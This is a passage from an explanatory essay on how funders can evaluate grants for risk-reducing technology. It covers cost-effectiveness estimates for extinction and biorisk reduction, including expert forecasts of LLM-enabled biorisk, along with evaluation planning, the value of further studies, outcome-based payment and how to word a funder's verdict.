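C is the cost, N the number of disasters expected in a century, L the life-years lost in each, and R the share of the risk that the spending removes. For human extinction, they took L to be 10^16 life-years, which assumes ten billion people alive at a time for roughly another million years. They assumed R was 1 per cent and used three methods to estimate N. The estimated cost per life-year ranged from $0.125 to $1,600, so even the highest estimate is far below the $100,000 that rich countries often accept in health care.

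That range leaves out uncertainty about R, which the authors assumed rather than measured. If the spending removed 0.1 per cent of the risk, every figure would be ten times higher. They describe their risk estimates as rough guesses and suggest more research on these risks before anyone commits large sums.

The result also depends heavily on counting benefits to people who do not exist yet. When Millett and Snyder-Beattie discounted future benefits by 5 per cent a year, their most pessimistic method gave a cost of $330,000 to $16 million per life-year, which is worse value than ordinary health care.

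The estimate of L also leaves out every other danger. If humanity had a 20 per cent chance of dying out in each century from other causes, it could expect to last about five centuries instead of ten thousand. L would be about 2,000 times smaller, and the cost per life-year would range from about $250 to $3 million. Someone who expects those dangers to fade within a few centuries can reasonably use a figure much closer to the original.

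A more recent estimate covers defences that grants have helped to develop. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI models gained certain abilities. With safeguards on the models and compulsory screening of DNA orders, the estimate fell to 0.4 per cent. That drop of 1.1 percentage points would prevent at least 1,100 deaths a year on average (0.011 × 100,000).

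A funder of DNA screening can't claim credit for those lives, because the experts judged the two defences together and assumed a law that forces companies to screen. The panel was well qualified, with 27 of the 46 experts in Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reporting expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. Yet the median respondent expected AI models to match a top team of virologists on a written troubleshooting test only after 2030, and the researchers found that models had already done so. The forecasters in the novice trial made the opposite error and overestimated how much models would help in a laboratory. Neither error shows whether the 0.4 per cent is too high or too low.

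Some estimates depend on an important input that is easy to miss. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses historical cases, expert opinion and comparable events to estimate that certain AI abilities might raise the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15 to 1.0 per cent, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. Dividing 12,000 by the rise of 0.85 percentage points gives an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic in this model. The estimate of added deaths rises or falls in proportion to that average.

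*How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth* uses forecasts from a tournament to value a 1 per cent cut in the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at $8.4 billion, assuming a life is worth $7 million and future benefits are discounted by 3 per cent a year. At that value, a $1 million grant would be worthwhile if it removed one part in 840,000 of the risk. Almost any AI safety project could claim an effect that small, and nobody could distinguish it from zero.

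*Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, a review of ways for a funder to set a minimum standard, similarly recommends estimating intermediate outputs. It rates randomised trials as impossible for this purpose and direct estimates of risk reduction as a "maybe". A funder could therefore compare AI safety grants by whether developers adopted the resulting tools and whether the tools passed tests, and keep the price of catastrophe as a rough check on the total budget.

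### Planning before the money goes out

Evaluators can't recover most of the inputs to the formula if nobody recorded them at the start. The *Magenta Book* (2026), the UK Government's official evaluation guide, tells departments to design the evaluation alongside the programme, and notes that they may need to collect baseline data and find a comparison group before the programme begins. For the invented grant, the plan could fit on one page.

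| When | What the foundation does |
|---|---|
| Before inviting applications | Lists the 1,000 most exposed projects and chooses one main measure, such as the share that accepted a repair in the past three months |
| On the application form | Asks permission to contact every applicant later, including those it rejects |
| When it decides | Saves each applicant's score and rank |
| Before the first payment | Records how many of the 1,000 already use a similar tool, and runs the best general AI agent on the same task |
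| Two years after the award | Counts users and checks a sample |
| One year after the funding ends | Counts again, with money it set aside at the start |

Choosing one main measure in advance stops the foundation from picking the most flattering result later.

The *Magenta Book* allows departments to make a survey a condition of applying for a grant. It also suggests phasing a programme in, which would suit a free tool whose makers can help only a few maintainers at once. The foundation could choose by lottery which projects get help this year and which wait until next year, then compare the two groups before the second gets help. The method fails if the benefits take longer than a year to appear.

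Getting permission to use data can take longer than the project. Officials spent two years negotiating agreements to link different departments' records for one UK programme for families. A foundation that wants companies' records of installed repairs should therefore ask for them before it announces the grant.

The *Magenta Book* says there is "no standard proportion" of a programme's cost that should go on evaluation. It recommends spending more on evaluating programmes that are costly, uncertain, prominent or likely to teach something useful, and only lightly monitoring routine ones. Itad's *Value of Evaluation* (2016), written for the UK's former aid department, ties the cost of an evaluation to its expected value, which depends on how people will use the evaluation.

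### When another study is worth its cost

Suppose the foundation is considering spending a further £2 million to raise coverage from 4 to 40 per cent. If the tool's efficacy is 50 per cent, the extra coverage would avoid £1.26 million in losses a year, or £3.78 million over three years, for a net gain of £1.78 million. If efficacy is only 10 per cent, it would avoid £756,000 over three years, for a net loss of £1.24 million. The foundation thinks the two efficacy figures are equally likely.

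Without more evidence, the foundation should pay, because the average gain is about £270,000. If a perfect study first revealed the true efficacy, the foundation would pay only if the tool worked. It would gain £1.78 million half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of £890,000. The study is therefore worth up to £620,000, the difference between the two averages.

Real studies make mistakes. The table shows the value of studies that give the right answer with different probabilities.

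| Chance that the study is right | What the foundation does if the study says the tool fails | Value of the study |
|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent | Keeps the £2 million | £620,000 |
| 80 per cent | Keeps the £2 million | £320,000 |
| 55 per cent | Pays anyway | Nothing |

The weakest study isn't worth doing even if it is free, because it can't change the decision. After bad news from it, the foundation would still think there was a 45 per cent chance that the tool works, and paying would still bring an average gain of about £120,000. IDinsight, a research organisation that advises development funders, also warns against studies that can't affect a decision. It argues that precise measurement of a programme may not help much if politics leaves only one option.

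IDinsight estimates how likely a client is to choose wrongly without a study, then simulates thousands of possible results to see how often the study would lead to a better choice. It was still testing the method, and says a formal calculation may not be feasible for some projects. Talking through the decision can still help, because a client may discover that most of its staff already favour a different programme.

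The study also uses money that could have paid for something else. GiveWell includes this in its estimates, and Brown's *How does research affect philanthropy?* gives an example. A $2 million study has a 30 per cent chance of persuading GiveWell to move $10 million a year, for ten years, from a programme ten times as good as giving people cash to one that is eleven times as good. Before discounting, the expected gain is worth $30 million in cash gifts (0.30 × $10 million × 10 years × 1). Spending the $2 million on the existing programme would have done as much good as $20 million in cash gifts, so the study is worthwhile only if its chance of changing GiveWell's mind is above 20 per cent.

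In 2025 GiveWell made 18 grants, worth about $39 million, specifically to improve later decisions. *Valuing Information as a Philanthropic Funder* (Brown, Salisbury and Ball, 2025) describes studies that affected tens or even hundreds of millions of dollars of later grants. Most funders of defensive technology move far less money, so they can justify fewer studies. They could share the cost of one, such as a large trial of far-UVC lamps in schools.

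### Paying for adoption

Most grants pay up front, so the funder bears the risk that nobody will use the tool. Owocki argues that retroactive funding, which rewards work after it has proved useful, suits d/acc particularly well. The funder then has to judge only what a tool has done, and developers have a reason to care whether it gets installed.

However, a small team has to pay salaries while it builds, so retroactive funding favours people who have savings or investors. It also weakens additionality, because money that arrives after a tool exists can't have caused it unless the developers expected to be paid and would not have built it otherwise. A new funder with no record of paying will have little such influence.

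Tying payment to a measure also encourages people to pursue the measure instead of the purpose. Suppose the foundation pays £10,000 for each listed project that uses the tool, and the projects have the same weights as in the earlier example of weighted coverage. Big projects are harder to sign up, so in the same time the team can get either ten big ones or 40 small ones.

| What the team does | Weighted coverage | Earnings at £10,000 per project | Earnings at £57,000 per point of weighted coverage |
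|---|---|---|---|
| Signs up 10 big projects | 7 per cent | £100,000 | £400,000 |
| Signs up 40 small projects | 1.3 per cent | £400,000 | £76,000 |

Paying per project gives the team four times as much for doing about a fifth of the good. Paying by weighted coverage fixes this but gives the team a reason to argue about the weights. Under either measure, the foundation could also end up paying the team for projects that would have adopted the tool anyway, so it should pay only for use above the baseline.

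People published spam packages on npm when popularity earned money. DARPA's $1.4 million deployment prize had a different problem, since it could succeed without anyone outside the teams adopting their systems.

Paying for a fall in attacks would be closer to the purpose, but the number of attacks varies so much from year to year that a team could gain or lose its payment by chance, however good or bad its work was.

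A reasonable compromise for the invented grant would be to pay £700,000 up front and hold back £300,000 that depends on weighted coverage one year after the team stops helping maintainers with installation. Someone outside the team would measure the coverage. The foundation would also track a second measure that doesn't affect the payment, such as the share of repairs that maintainers have kept. If coverage rises while the second measure falls, the foundation should find out why before it pays.

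### Wording the verdict

Funders often write that a grant "helped to protect" a number of users, which turns a count of users into a claim about safety. A clearer verdict states each of the three results separately.

| Result | Form of words |
|---|---|
| Output | "By [date], the grant had produced [thing]. People outside the team can [or cannot] get it and use it." |
| Adoption | "On [date], [number] of [total] exposed users were using it, compared with [number] before the grant. [Name] checked this by [method]. We estimate that [number] of them would not have used it without the grant, because [comparison]." |
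| Risk reduction, measured | "Harm fell by [amount], compared with [group or place without the tool]. The plausible range is [range]." |
| Risk reduction, estimated | "Nobody has measured a change in harm. We estimate [range], using measurements of [inputs] and our own judgement of [inputs]." |
| Risk reduction, unknown | "We do not know whether anyone is safer. [Test] would help to settle it." |

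For the invented grant, the foundation could write: "The grant produced a working tool that anyone can download. In the tool's fourth year, 40 of the 1,000 most important projects used it, and we estimate that 20 of them would not have without our money. Nobody has measured a change in attacks. We estimate that the grant prevents between £28,000 and £700,000 of harm a year, based on a count of users, laboratory tests of the tool and our judgement of the rest."

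The foundation should not average the three results into a single score. BioWatch would get full marks for output and deployment, and a middling average would hide that nobody knows whether it can detect an attack.
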